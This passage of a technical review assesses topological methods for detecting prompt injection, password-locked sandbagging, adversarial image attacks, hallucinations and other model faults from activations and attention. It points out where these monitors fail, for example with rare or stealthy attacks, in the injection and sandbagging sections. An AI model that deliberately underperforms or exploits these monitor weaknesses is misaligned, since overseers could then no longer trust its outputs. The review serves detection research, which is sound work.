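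The method also works on smaller sets of prompts. At layers 16 and 32 of Mistral, 30 subsamples of 100 prompts per condition were enough for perfect classification, although layer 1 needed at least 500 subsamples. Smaller sets are useful in practice because a barcode for 4,096 prompts took about 37 seconds on a data-centre GPU. Each set must still be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026) criticise this requirement in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* and conclude that the method can't assess a single response or work in real time.

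The test subsamples also contain few new prompts. Fay and colleagues draw 64 subsamples of 4,096 prompts per condition from only 31,134 prompts, so each prompt appears in about eight subsamples on average. If each subsample is a random draw from the whole condition, more than 99% of the prompts in a test subsample also appear in at least one training subsample. They call the subsamples independent but don't report setting aside separate prompts for testing.

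This overlap probably didn't create the perfect score, since linear classifiers do almost as well on single prompts they haven't seen. But it does mean that the score describes one fixed pair of data sets, so drawing more subsamples from that pair can't show whether the difference would appear in other prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave their single-prompt linear probes a harder test of this kind. They trained the probes on other texts, which contained no jailbreaks or malicious instructions, and the probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layer of each of the six models.

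Fay and colleagues accept that linear probes separate the two kinds of prompt very well. They argue that a barcode describes how the points relate to one another, whereas a probe doesn't explain what differs geometrically. Barcodes from different models can also be compared directly, unlike probe directions, which are tied to one model's coordinates. This is a reasonable case for using barcodes to describe activations, although differences in scale complicate comparisons of mean H0 death between models. However, the clean and poisoned prompts differ in ways other than the attack, so their barcodes can't explain the attack's effect.

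### Text source, length and the second task

The clean test prompts use texts from HotPotQA, a question-answering data set whose entries typically have several paragraphs. Most of the poisoned prompts use paragraphs from SQuAD, another question-answering data set. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose longer texts for the clean test prompts because the poisoned prompts in their training data were longer than the clean ones, and they wanted to make sure that a probe had not just learned to measure length.

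That is a sensible check for a probe trained on other data, but Fay and colleagues train and test their classifier on this same mixture, so it could be detecting the source or length of the text. They don't report a comparison between HotPotQA prompts and SQuAD prompts that contain no injection, which would show how much of the difference remains without an injection.

Adding a second task to a prompt could produce much of the same pattern, even if the task were harmless. The template directs the last token towards the tasks in the prompt, and most poisoned prompts add one of several thousand tasks to the user's own. If each added task moves the vector in its own direction, the effect resembles adding independent noise, which makes components merge later and loops form later. Some clean prompts contain two requests from the user, so the data set could be used to test this explanation, but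 Fay and colleagues don't compare them with the prompts that contain one request.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their linear probe on Phi-3 mini with more closely matched clean and poisoned prompts. They took 1,204 clean prompts with SQuAD paragraphs and made poisoned versions by inserting a second question about the same paragraph. The AUROC was 0.98 at layer 1 and at least 0.99 at the later layers tested. They report the same five values for a separate control with translation tasks, so one set may be a copying error. When they added the same questions to the clean texts as ordinary prose, phrased like "you may be wondering", the AUROC fell to 0.62 at layer 1 and 0.58 at layer 8 but stayed at about 0.99 from layer 16 onwards.

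Early layers therefore seem to reflect mainly the presence of a question, and later layers the presence of an instruction to the model. This is a problem for the claim that topological compression emerges early in the network, because without a similar control for barcodes, the early part of the signal could come from the extra text alone.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) finds that in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, compliance with injected instructions depends mainly on a low-dimensional linear subspace in the final third of the network. This region is also the best place to detect the attacks. The finding is compatible with an early topological difference, since a model can represent an instruction in its early layers while later layers determine whether it complies. But an early alarm would then show only that the model has processed an injection. Stealthy attacks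 also take different paths through the early layers, so a signature found in those layers may not hold for all attacks. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones by their internal activations, without using topology.

Fay and colleagues looked for a link between the model's behaviour and a non-topological measure of local spread. For each prompt, they found the 30 nearest neighbours and divided the variance outside the main direction by the variance along it. In the middle layers, this ratio was higher than for clean prompts when the model executed or ignored the injected task, and lower when it refused.

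One of their controls casts doubt on this result. They pooled clean and poisoned prompts, split the pool at random into two balanced groups, and found systematic differences between the groups that mirrored those between clean and poisoned prompts. Two random halves of one pool should not differ systematically, but they take this as confirmation. They also chose 30 neighbours because that number tended to give the largest gap between clean and poisoned prompts.

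### A cloud of neurons for one prompt

Fay and colleagues' other analysis does give a barcode for a single prompt. It plots each unit of the model as a point whose x-coordinate is its activation in one layer and whose y-coordinate is its activation in another. Suppose four units have activations 1, 2, −1 and 0 in one layer, and 1.1, 1.9, −1 and 0.8 in the next. The first three points lie on or near the diagonal, where activations don't change, and the fourth lies 0.8 above it. For consecutive layers in a real model, most points lie near the diagonal, and the points for units whose activations change a lot can form loops away from it.

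Fay and colleagues computed the total persistence of these loops for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts in each of three models. In Mistral 7B, clean prompts had the higher average in early layers and poisoned prompts in later ones, with a marked divergence around layer 12, which they describe as a phase transition. In Llama 3 8B, the averages cross at about layer 15 or later. In Phi-3 mini, they never cross, and clean prompts keep the higher average. Someone building a monitor for a new model could not assume that the averages cross at the same layer, or even that poisoned prompts have the higher average in later layers.

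As a permutation control, Fay and colleagues rescaled the activations in each layer to mean zero and variance one, then shuffled the units. Shuffling keeps the values within each layer but breaks the pairing of units between layers. The difference between clean and poisoned prompts disappeared, so it depends on how individual units change from one layer to the next. Without shuffling, the difference was still visible for layers three apart but had largely gone for layers ten apart.

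The shuffling control doesn't show that loops are needed to detect the difference, because shuffling also destroys the ordinary correlation between the two layers. If poisoned prompts change the activations more at some layer, the points spread farther from the diagonal and any loops tend to get larger. The correlation coefficient would therefore be a natural baseline, but Fay and colleagues don't report it.

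Each prompt has its own total persistence, which could serve as a per-input score, but Fay and colleagues report averages and significance tests instead of an AUROC. They also suggest a way to choose layers without knowing which prompts are poisoned. The layers where total loop persistence varied most across all prompts also tended to show the largest difference between the two groups, with rank correlations of 0.78 in Mistral, 0.50 in Phi-3 mini and 0.93 in Llama 3 8B.

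Part of this correlation follows from using equal numbers of clean and poisoned prompts. If a share $p$ of the prompts is poisoned and the group averages differ by $\Delta$, that difference adds

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

to the overall variance. With half the prompts poisoned, it adds $0.25\Delta^2$. With 1% poisoned, it adds only about $0.01\Delta^2$, 25 times less, so the method may not find the right layers when attacks are rare.

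### Models with a hidden password

For the password experiment, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The training answers were correct only when the prompt contained the password. This imitates sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. They ran held-out questions through the models with and without the password, and the logistic regression again separated the subsamples perfectly.

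The direction of the change was less consistent. In Llama, loops formed later at all five layers without the password, when the model hides its ability. In Mistral, this was true only at layers 1 and 8. From layer 16 onwards, loops formed earlier without the password, and at layer 32 their mean birth was 14.6 lower than with it.

Fay and colleagues note that the influence of mean H0 death also changes sign between layers in Mistral, yet they conclude that topological compression is consistent across both kinds of attack. The number of loops supports this conclusion better, since it was higher with the password in nine of the ten comparisons.

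The sample size is also a problem, because a subsample can't contain 4,096 different questions if there are only 3,347 in total, and the held-out set must be smaller still. Fay and colleagues must have either drawn some questions more than once or used smaller subsamples, but they don't say which. Repeated questions would put several points in the same place and distort the H0 barcode.

The password itself is another likely cause of the separation, because it appears in every prompt of one group and none of the other. Even the original models would probably represent the two groups differently. Running the same prompts through them would show how much of the difference comes from the hidden behaviour, but Fay and colleagues report no such control.

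### Attacks on image-and-text models

Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*, avoid several of these problems by comparing each attacked input with its own original. They tested CLIP and BLIP, which convert images and captions into vectors in a shared space. These models can classify a photograph by finding the label whose vector is closest to the photograph's. An attacker alters the photograph slightly so that a wrong label becomes the closest.

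Vu and colleagues treat the image vectors $X$ and the text vectors $Y$ as two point clouds and compare their total persistence:

$$L_{\mathrm{TP}}(X,Y)=\sum_i\left|\mathrm{Pers}_i(X)-\mathrm{Pers}_i(Y)\right|,\qquad \mathrm{Pers}_i(X)=\sum_{(b,d)\in D_i(X)}(d-b)^\alpha.$$

Here $D_i$ is the diagram in dimension $i$, and $\alpha$ controls how much weight long bars receive. They also use a multi-scale kernel, which compares the two diagrams point by point. The kernel measures similarity, but it also grows when the diagrams contain more features or longer-lived ones, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean that the images and text match less well.

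The experiments began with 10,000 test images from each data set and used only those for which an attack succeeded. The clean images were replaced step by step with their attacked versions while the text stayed the same, so any change came from the images. The summary covers 65 combinations of model, data set and attack.

| Measure | Rises steadily | Falls steadily | No steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
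| Total persistence | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Multi-scale kernel | 32 | 26 | 7 |

Total persistence is fairly consistent, and five of its seven exceptions involve the simplest attack, which alters the image in a single step. The kernel depends much more on the data. With CLIP, it usually rises on CIFAR-10 but falls in all 25 combinations on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Someone using the kernel to detect attacks would first have to learn whether it rises or falls under attack on their own data.

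Vu and colleagues suggest that attacks raise total H0 persistence by scattering the points. An attack only has to make the wrong label the closest, so it needn't move the image into the tight cluster that real images of that class form. They simulated clusters of 500 and 1,000 points and found that the minimum spanning tree got longer as the clusters became looser. This shows that scattering is enough to raise total H0 persistence, but it isn't evidence that attacks cause scattering, because the scattering was built into the simulation. If this explanation is right, the signal mostly reflects distances between points, as mean H0 death does in the language models.

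Vu and colleagues build a detector by calculating how much the topological measure would change if each image vector moved slightly, then adding this information to an existing batch test. In their CLIP experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the topological versions detected attacked batches more often than the original test, with false alarms on around 5% of clean batches. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the approach as consistently and significantly better than existing defences, but the main comparison is with other batch tests.

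The values for individual images also differ visibly between clean and attacked ones, which suggests that a per-input score might work. Computing these values exactly requires adding each image to a clean reference set and running a separate filtration. Vu and colleagues consider this too much computation, so they process the whole batch in one filtration, which makes each image's value depend on the other images in the batch. They consider the resulting error acceptable when the clean reference set is much larger than the batch.

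## Experiments that score one prompt or answer in language models

A language model computes a vector for every token and attention weights between tokens, so a single prompt or answer can have its own barcode. Researchers have used these barcodes to look for made-up answers, ambiguous questions and poor reasoning. Some compute them from the vectors or attention weights of the model that reads the prompt and generates the answer. Others run the finished text through a separate model, which also works when the original model's internals are unavailable but can only detect problems that show up in the text.

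### From one text to a barcode

The barcode can come from a text's token vectors at one layer or from an attention graph, in which the distance between two tokens is one minus the attention weight. In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so each pair of tokens has one weight. For example, suppose a prompt has tokens P1 and P2, the answer has tokens A1 and A2, and one attention head assigns these weights.

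| Attention from | to P1 | to P2 | to A1 | to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 0.7 | – | – | 0.3 |
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

P1 and P2 are the closest pair, at distance 0.3. A1 connects to P2 at 0.4, and A2 connects to A1 at 0.5. The graph therefore has three finite H0 bars, of lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.8 the edge between P1 and A2 closes a loop through all four tokens, and at 0.9 the two remaining edges fill it.

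*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) instead treats each attention head as a point whose coordinates are all the weights in that head. For written reasoning, the points are usually sentences, which a sentence encoder converts into vectors.

All of these barcodes depend on the length of the text. A text with $n$ distinct token vectors has exactly $n-1$ finite H0 bars, so total persistence and entropy tend to grow with length, while the five longest bars make up a smaller share of the total. If all bars are equally long, this share is 5/9 for 10 tokens and 5/19 for 20. Averaging over the bars doesn't fully solve the problem. The mean bar tends to shrink with length in a point cloud, but it can grow in an attention graph because each token's weights must sum to one. A token that attends equally to 10 tokens is at distance 0.9 from each, and one that attends equally to 100 is at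 distance 0.99. Treating heads as points fixes the number of bars, but each point then has $n^2$ coordinates, and the distances typically grow with $\sqrt{n}$.

A score can separate two groups of texts simply because one group is longer. One way to check for this is to measure how well token count alone separates the groups.

### Hallucinated answers

Many systems retrieve documents and have a language model answer from them. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) introduces TOHA, a method meant to detect answers that the documents don't support. TOHA sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero and adds up the lengths of the remaining H0 bars. The sum is the smallest total edge length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. TOHA then divides the sum by the number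 of answer tokens, which removes the most direct effect of answer length.

In the example above, the bar of 0.3 disappears and the score is (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45. Suppose instead that A1 gave 0.35 to each prompt token and A2 gave 0.25 to every token, including itself. The bars would then be 0.65 and 0.75, and the score 0.70. A high score means the answer tokens have no strong link to anything before them.

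Averaging each answer token's largest attention weight to an earlier token, then subtracting that average from one, is a simpler way to get nearly the same number. Linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most connects them all to the prompt, so the score can't exceed this value, and in both examples the two are equal. Bazarova and colleagues compare their score with several other attention statistics, including entropy and attention to the first token, but not with this simpler one.

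Only some attention heads are useful, so Bazarova and colleagues use 100 labelled answers to rank the heads by how much higher each head's score is on hallucinated answers than on supported ones. They average the scores of the best heads, up to ten, choosing the number that gives the highest AUROC on the same 100 answers. They test on a separate quarter of the data and repeat the procedure over five splits.

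The TOHA experiments covered five models on question answering (MS MARCO, CoQA and SQuAD) and summarisation (CNN/DM with recent news, and XSum). The table compares TOHA with two of the eight baselines. Maximum entropy measures uncertainty in the model's output probabilities. SelfCheckGPT generates extra answers, 20 in these experiments, and checks whether they agree. Each cell gives the AUROCs of TOHA, maximum entropy and SelfCheckGPT, in that order.

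| Data | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | .76 / .68 / .67 | .65 / .65 / .60 | .67 / .62 / .61 | – | – |
| CNN/DM and news | .60 / .60 / .59 | .56 / .59 / .60 | .56 / .53 / .60 | – | – |
| CoQA | .89 / .73 / .93 | .90 / .65 / .77 | .92 / .66 / .88 | .84 / .82 / .95 | .79 / .85 / .75 |
| SQuAD | .96 / .75 / .83 | .87 / .73 / .78 | .88 / .78 / .75 | .87 / .60 / .78 | .77 / .47 / .77 |
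| XSum | .66 / .71 / .71 | .68 / .56 / .67 | .66 / .59 / .61 | .65 / .65 / .75 | .69 / .60 / .72 |

TOHA beats maximum entropy in 15 of the 21 comparisons and SelfCheckGPT in 13. It also takes much less computation than SelfCheckGPT, which is about seven times slower even with a single extra answer. On the two newest models, though, TOHA beats SelfCheckGPT in only two of six comparisons. (All five models date from 2023 or 2024.)

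The high scores are all on CoQA and SQuAD, and the labels may partly explain this. For both data sets, Bazarova and colleagues counted an answer as supported if it matched a reference answer exactly, and as hallucinated only if it had little overlap with any reference answer and GPT-4o agreed. They left out the answers in between. Since reference answers in reading comprehension are often short phrases taken from the passage, the remaining task is close to telling copied text from uncopied text. XSum has no such filter, and the AUROC there is never above 0.69.

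The selected heads fit this explanation. Many of them are among the model's strongest copying heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. When there is nothing to copy, these heads tend to attend to the first token of the prompt. The score may miss such cases because it counts the first token as part of the prompt. If an answer token gave the first token a weight of 1, the score would treat the answer token as perfectly supported.

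Some evidence suggests that the method carries over to other data. In Mistral, heads chosen on one data set worked about as well on XSum and CNN/DM as heads chosen on those sets, although scores there were low to begin with. A better test used no hallucination labels and averaged the four strongest copying heads. The AUROC on CoQA was 0.89 for Llama 2 7B, almost the same as before, but for Mistral it fell from 0.89 to 0.77.

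The link between answer and prompt seems to matter more than topology in general. Bazarova and colleagues trained classifiers on different attention features from all heads of Mistral. On CoQA, the classifier trained on the prompt–answer score reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.69 for ordinary barcode and graph statistics.

Answer length still affects the score after the division. The score works less well on one-word answers, which have only one bar to measure. In long answers, a few invented words barely change the average. If five invented tokens each score 0.5 higher than normal, they raise the average by 0.25 in a 10-token answer but by only 0.0125 in a 200-token answer.

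*HalluZig* (2026) uses zigzag persistence to follow the attention graph from layer to layer. It reports that the method outperforms strong baselines, transfers between models and detects hallucinations before the answer is complete. Unlike TOHA, it trains a supervised classifier on the topological features, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes. Its main limitation is that long texts require a lot of computation.

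### Ill-posed questions

"When did India conduct the nuclear test at Pokhran?" has no single answer, because there was more than one test. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, tried to recognise such questions before the model answers. They take the question's token vectors at one layer, compress them with principal component analysis, and describe the cloud with seven numbers:

- For H0, the mean lifetime, the entropy divided by its maximum, and the share of the five longest bars.
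- For H1, the total and maximum lifetimes divided by the cloud's diameter, the normalised entropy, and whether there are any loops.

A logistic regression then classifies the question. Jiang and colleagues tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, on two data sets. AmbigQA pairs ambiguous questions with clear versions of them, with 2,370 questions in each test set. CLAMBER has eight classes of ill-posed questions and one of well-posed questions, with 640 questions in each test set. The main baseline is a classifier that uses the activations of seven selected neurons. The scores are macro-F1, the average across classes of F1, which combines precision and recall.

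| Method | AmbigQA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|
| All seven numbers | 78.6 | 39.4 |
| H0 only | 78.6 | 36.5 |
| H1 only | 66.7 | 25.3 |
| Seven neurons | 75.5 | 36.6 |
| Asking the model, with examples | 54.1 | 35.8 |

Including loops does not improve results on AmbigQA and adds about three points on CLAMBER. The topological features outperform the seven neurons on average, but the neurons did better for three of the eight models on AmbigQA. A classifier that used the whole activation vector would have been a stronger baseline.

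Length could explain much of the AmbigQA result. Making a question clear usually means adding words, such as a date or "the first test", so the clear versions are probably longer. If so, the share of the five longest bars is a fairly direct measure of length. The scores also differ little between models, ranging only from 78.0 to 79.3, while those of the seven neurons range from 66.5 to 83.6. A signal from inside the models would normally vary more, whereas a question has nearly the same length for every model.

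Jiang and colleagues report neither the lengths nor a classifier that uses length alone, so this remains a guess. If the lengths in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, the averages would have to differ by 1.6 standard deviations, a large gap, for length alone to reach about 79% accuracy.

On CLAMBER, the classifier detected every question that came with contradictory examples, for all eight models. The prompts for these questions are probably longer and look different from the rest. It recognised only 27% to 33% of the well-posed questions, so it would raise many false alarms. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested separately on each data set and don't report training on one and testing on the other.

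They also prove that two of the seven numbers separate well-posed from ambiguous questions, but only under demanding conditions. A large gap between two groups of tokens lengthens only one bar, and taking the mean over all the bars dilutes the increase. For questions of up to 21 tokens with two possible meanings, the proof requires a gap more than 20 times the distance at which the tokens of every well-posed question are already connected. The experiments give no evidence that real gaps are that wide.

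Jiang and colleagues also use the seven numbers to steer the model. For a new question, they find training questions with similar barcodes and use the activations from those questions to push the model towards asking for clarification. This gave acceptable responses in 51% of cases, compared with 27% for steering with the selected neurons. They tested it only on questions that the model had answered badly, so the result doesn't show how often steering would make the model ask for clarification of a clear request.

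### Tracing an answer to its evidence

Fayyazi and colleagues use H0 barcodes to find which retrieved documents an answer depends on. Their documents are 587 security log entries from one simulated attack in October 2025, of which 20 record the attack. They divide the logs into ten time windows and proceed as follows:

1. Give a model the logs from one window together with a fixed answer, and compute the H0 barcode of the answer's token vectors at every layer.
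2. Delete one log and compute the barcodes again for the same answer.
3. Add up the 1-Wasserstein distances between the old and new barcodes over all layers.
4. Sort the logs by this total, find the largest gap between neighbouring values, and flag every log above it.

(To save computation, they first delete logs in groups and examine only the most influential groups one log at a time.)

This design removes the usual length problem, because the answer has the same tokens, and so the same number of bars, in every run. A smaller problem is that deleting a long log shortens the context more than deleting a short one. Fayyazi and colleagues don't report a control for this.

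The reported average accuracy is above 97%, but flagging nothing would be 96.6% accurate. The counts are more informative and can be calculated from the published accuracies and F1 scores. Each cell gives the number of attack logs found, out of 20, and the number of false alarms. The answer repeats words from the logs in the direct case and avoids them in the indirect case. The judge is the same language model, asked which logs support the answer.

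| Model | Direct, topology | Direct, judge | Indirect, topology | Indirect, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11 / 0 | 20 / 18 | 9 / 1 | 17 / 125 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 / 3 | 11 / 47 | 3 / 16 | 11 / 157 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 / 0 | 18 / 10 | 9 / 3 | 13 / 66 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 10 / 0 | 19 / 21 | 6 / 6 | 13 / 171 |

Except with Gemma, the topological method raises few false alarms but misses at least nine of the 20 attack logs. It often finds about one attack log per window, probably because the largest gap tends to come right after the top log. The judge finds more attack logs but becomes almost useless when the answer shares no words with the logs.

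The gap rule always flags at least one log, even if no log has much influence. Every window in the experiment contained at least one attack log, so this weakness could not show up in the results. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the answers from the true attack logs, so the experiment also doesn't show how the method performs on a model's own mistakes.

The barcodes may not be necessary. The answer's tokens are the same before and after a deletion, so one could simply measure how far each token's vector moves. Fayyazi and colleagues don't include this baseline.

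### Machine-written text

Detecting machine-written text was an early use of attention graphs. In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) ran each text through BERT, an older language model that reads text but doesn't write it. Their scores therefore describe how BERT processes the finished text, and can be computed without access to the model that wrote it.

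BERT's tokens can attend in both directions, so Kushnareva and colleagues connect two tokens if either attention weight between them is above a threshold. For every attention head, they compute three groups of features. The first counts components, loops and edges at several thresholds. The second summarises the H0 and H1 barcodes, and the third measures how closely the graph resembles simple patterns, such as every token attending to the previous one. A linear classifier then uses these features to separate human from machine text.

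Every text was cut to 128 tokens, a sensible control for length. In the news data, for example, the average length was 721 for human articles and 519 for machine articles. The cut can't equalise the lengths of texts that were already shorter than 128 tokens, as many of the product reviews probably were.

A classifier using the first group of features reached 86.9% accuracy on web text and GPT-2 output, compared with 68.1% for one based on word counts and 88.7% for a BERT model trained fully on the task. On product reviews and news, it reached only 59.6% and 63.0%, where guessing would give 50%, but the fully trained BERT scored about the same (60.1% and 62.9%). Kushnareva and colleagues also tested the classifiers on text from generators not used in training, and the topological ones tended to be the most robust. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022)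 later used the same kinds of features to judge whether sentences are acceptable.

Tulchinskii and colleagues (2023) used token vectors instead, and made length part of the measurement. They take samples of different sizes from a text's tokens and see how fast the total H0 persistence grows. For points that fill a $d$-dimensional region, the total for $n$ points grows roughly as

$$n^{(d-1)/d},$$

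so the growth rate gives an estimate of $d$, the persistent-homology dimension. They found an average dimension of about 9 for human text in several European languages, and about 1.5 less for machine text. The difference in growth is very small. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the total by 1.85 if the dimension is 9, and by 1.82 if it is 7.5. Short texts therefore give noisy estimates.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The 2021 study used GPT-2 and GROVER, both from 2019, and the 2023 study tested generators only up to GPT-3.5. Current models write very differently, so a detector's accuracy on those older generators is a poor guide to its accuracy on current ones.

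### Written chains of reasoning

*The Shape of Reasoning* (Tan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether topology can predict the quality of a written solution. Eight open models, with 7 to 235 billion parameters, each wrote solutions to 180 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Tan and colleagues split the solutions into steps, converted each step into a vector with a sentence encoder, and computed 28 features from the H0 and H1 barcodes.

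The quality measure is how closely the steps match those of an expert solution, using the same sentence vectors, and it does not include whether the final answer is right. It could therefore give a low score to a correct solution that takes an unusual route, or a high score to a wrong solution that uses the expected vocabulary.

On average, the topological features explained 23.6% of the variation in this score, compared with 6.4% for a set of simpler graph features. But 25 of the 28 topological features are independent, and with 180 solutions, 25 random features would explain about 14% on average by chance. After the standard correction for the number of features, the figures are 11.2% and 3.2%. When Tan and colleagues combined all 1,440 solutions, the topological features explained 8.5% before correction. They fitted and evaluated the regressions on the same solutions, so the results don't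 show how well the features would predict the quality of a new solution.

The graph baseline is also handicapped on solutions with 200 distinct steps or fewer. It groups similar steps into at most 200 clusters, or as many clusters as there are steps if the solution is shorter. Every step in these solutions gets its own cluster, so the graph is a chain with no loops.

Solution length may affect both the predictors and the outcome of the regression, because a longer solution has more H0 bars and more steps that could match an expert's. But the number of bars belongs to a group of closely related features, including entropy and total lifetime, that had no significant effect once the regression included the other features. This is some evidence against a pure length effect, although the other features can also depend on length.

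*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Chain of thought produces one sequence of steps, tree of thoughts explores several branches, and graph of thoughts can also merge them. The results for GPT-4o mini on the MATH data set were as follows.

| Prompting method | Accuracy | Mean number of components | Mean number of loops |
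|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 47.5% | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Tree | 61.7% | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Graph | 65.7% | 4.2 | 0.56 |

Li and colleagues conclude that richer topology goes with higher accuracy. But before computing the barcodes, they add information about each step's position to its vector using a different formula for each prompting method, so some of the difference in topology may come from the formulas. The pattern also doesn't hold for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the graph method had more components and loops than the chain method but was slightly less accurate (52.9% compared with 54.5%).

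Within each prompting method, accuracy was higher when everything the model explored contained more components and loops, but lower when the final path to the answer contained more of them. A monitor would therefore have to identify the steps on the final path before it could treat a loop as a good or bad sign. Li and colleagues also found that loops predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the time taken.

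## Studies of whole models: training runs, generalisation and backdoors

A model can be faulty even when its inputs are ordinary. Its training may have gone wrong, it may have memorised its examples without learning the task, or someone may have planted a backdoor in it. Researchers have looked for topological signs of these faults in training runs and in trained networks.

During a training run, engineers already track a model's loss, its accuracy on held-out data and changes in its outputs. A topological measure gives a warning only if it changes before these do. If it changes at the same time, it may still help to explain what happened.

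### Fine-tuning language models

Malhotra and colleagues directly compared when the topology and the outputs changed fastest during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of their four language models separately on helpful answers, on harmless answers and on a mixture, saving a checkpoint every five steps in the early phase. At each checkpoint they ran the same prompts and treated the final token's activation vectors as a point cloud. They used the Wasserstein distance between the H1 diagrams of successive checkpoints to measure how fast the loops changed, and the change in next-token probabilities between the same checkpoints to measure how fast the outputs changed. The table gives the step at which each speed peaked, with topology listed first and outputs second, for the three models with published timings.

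| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Phi-3 mini | 10 / 15 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 10 |

Topology peaked one checkpoint earlier in five of the nine runs and at the same checkpoint in the other four. It never peaked later, which is encouraging, but the checkpoints were five steps apart, so this is the smallest lead they could show. The lead shrinks in live use, because nobody can recognise a peak until the next value is lower. In Phi-3's helpful run, an engineer would learn at step 15 that topology had peaked at step 10, and by then the outputs would already be changing at their fastest.

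An early burst of change seems to be a normal part of fine-tuning, since it appeared in all four models. None of the runs was faulty, so the experiment can't show whether a faulty run would look different. Simpler measures of the same point clouds, such as the drift of the centre and the total variance, also show the burst, but they settle sooner than the loops do.

The burst also doesn't indicate what a model is learning. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the early phase with three random seeds in three of the models and tested whether the helpful, harmless and mixed runs differed. The p-values were 0.998, 0.92 and 0.93. Even if the training data made no difference, three values this close to 1 would be very unlikely. One possible reason is that runs with the same seed resemble each other. If each kind of training data has one run per seed, the three group averages lie close together, and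 a random regrouping usually pushes them apart. Shuffling only among runs with the same seed would be a more sensitive test.

By the end of training the runs had moved further apart, but each model had only one full-length run per kind of data, so no valid significance test was possible.

The three models without earlier instruction training refused about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, while the topology changed considerably. Malhotra and colleagues take this as a sign that topology can reveal changes that coarse behavioural measures do not detect. Refusal rates did not detect the change here, but the next-token probabilities also changed, and those can be compared without topology.

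### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden jump in test accuracy long after a network has learned its training examples. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) studies it in small networks that add two numbers modulo a prime, such as 197. Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network can solve the task by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles, so there is good reason to expect a loop in its representations.

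Tang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer and a fully connected network on 20% to 30% of all possible sums, for 60,000 steps. For the prime 197, their main point cloud was the network's 197 vectors for the numbers. With 30% of the sums, the transformer learned its training examples within a few thousand steps but didn't generalise until about step 15,000 to 20,000. Around that time, the lifetime of the longest-lived loop rose from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25. In the fully connected network, it rose to between 0.29 and 0.35. They centred and normalised each cloud first, so longer vectors alone can't explain the result.

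In the transformer, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the topology did, while in the fully connected network the two changed at about the same time. Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first finds a correct solution and then reorganises its representation into a tidier shape. Tracking the loops would therefore give no earlier warning than a labelled test set, though it might be a substitute where none exists.

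A control with shuffled labels supports the link to generalisation. With up to 10% of the training labels shuffled, the transformer still generalised and the long loop still formed. With 20% or more, the transformer failed to generalise within 60,000 steps, and the rank correlation between test accuracy and the longest loop lifetime in the number vectors fell from 0.69 to 0.08. This drop is weak evidence, because test accuracy stayed low and so varied too little to correlate with much. The stronger evidence is that the long loop developed less and less as the share of shuffled labels grew, even though the training time was the same.

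The signal also depends on the task and the network. Total loop lifetime tended to rise with test accuracy in the transformer, but in the hidden layers of the fully connected network it fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of about −0.7. On MNIST, the longest loop lifetime grew slowly with no sharp transition, while total lifetime peaked between steps 25,000 and 50,000 and then declined. Tang and colleagues could look for one dominant loop because they knew that modular addition is circular, but for most tasks nobody knows what shape a good solution should have.

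### Test error from correlations between units

Researchers also use topology to estimate how well a trained network will do on new data when there is no test set. They try to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between the network's performance on its training data and on new data.

*Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (Corneanu et al., 2020) treats the units of a network as points. Running many inputs through the network gives each unit a list of activations, and two units are close if their activations rise and fall together. A common choice of distance is one minus the correlation. Suppose three units have the activations (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 2, 1) on three inputs. The first two are perfectly correlated, so their distance is 0, while the first and third have a correlation of −1, so their distance is 2. Doubling a unit's activations doesn't change its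 distance to other units, so this method avoids the scale problem that affects activation graphs and many point clouds.

Corneanu's group then used linear regression to predict test error from topological features of the graph, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*. Ballester and colleagues later tested summaries of similar graphs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers and reported predictions competitive with other methods. Such a regression must be fitted to networks with known test errors, so it can replace the test set only for networks that resemble them.

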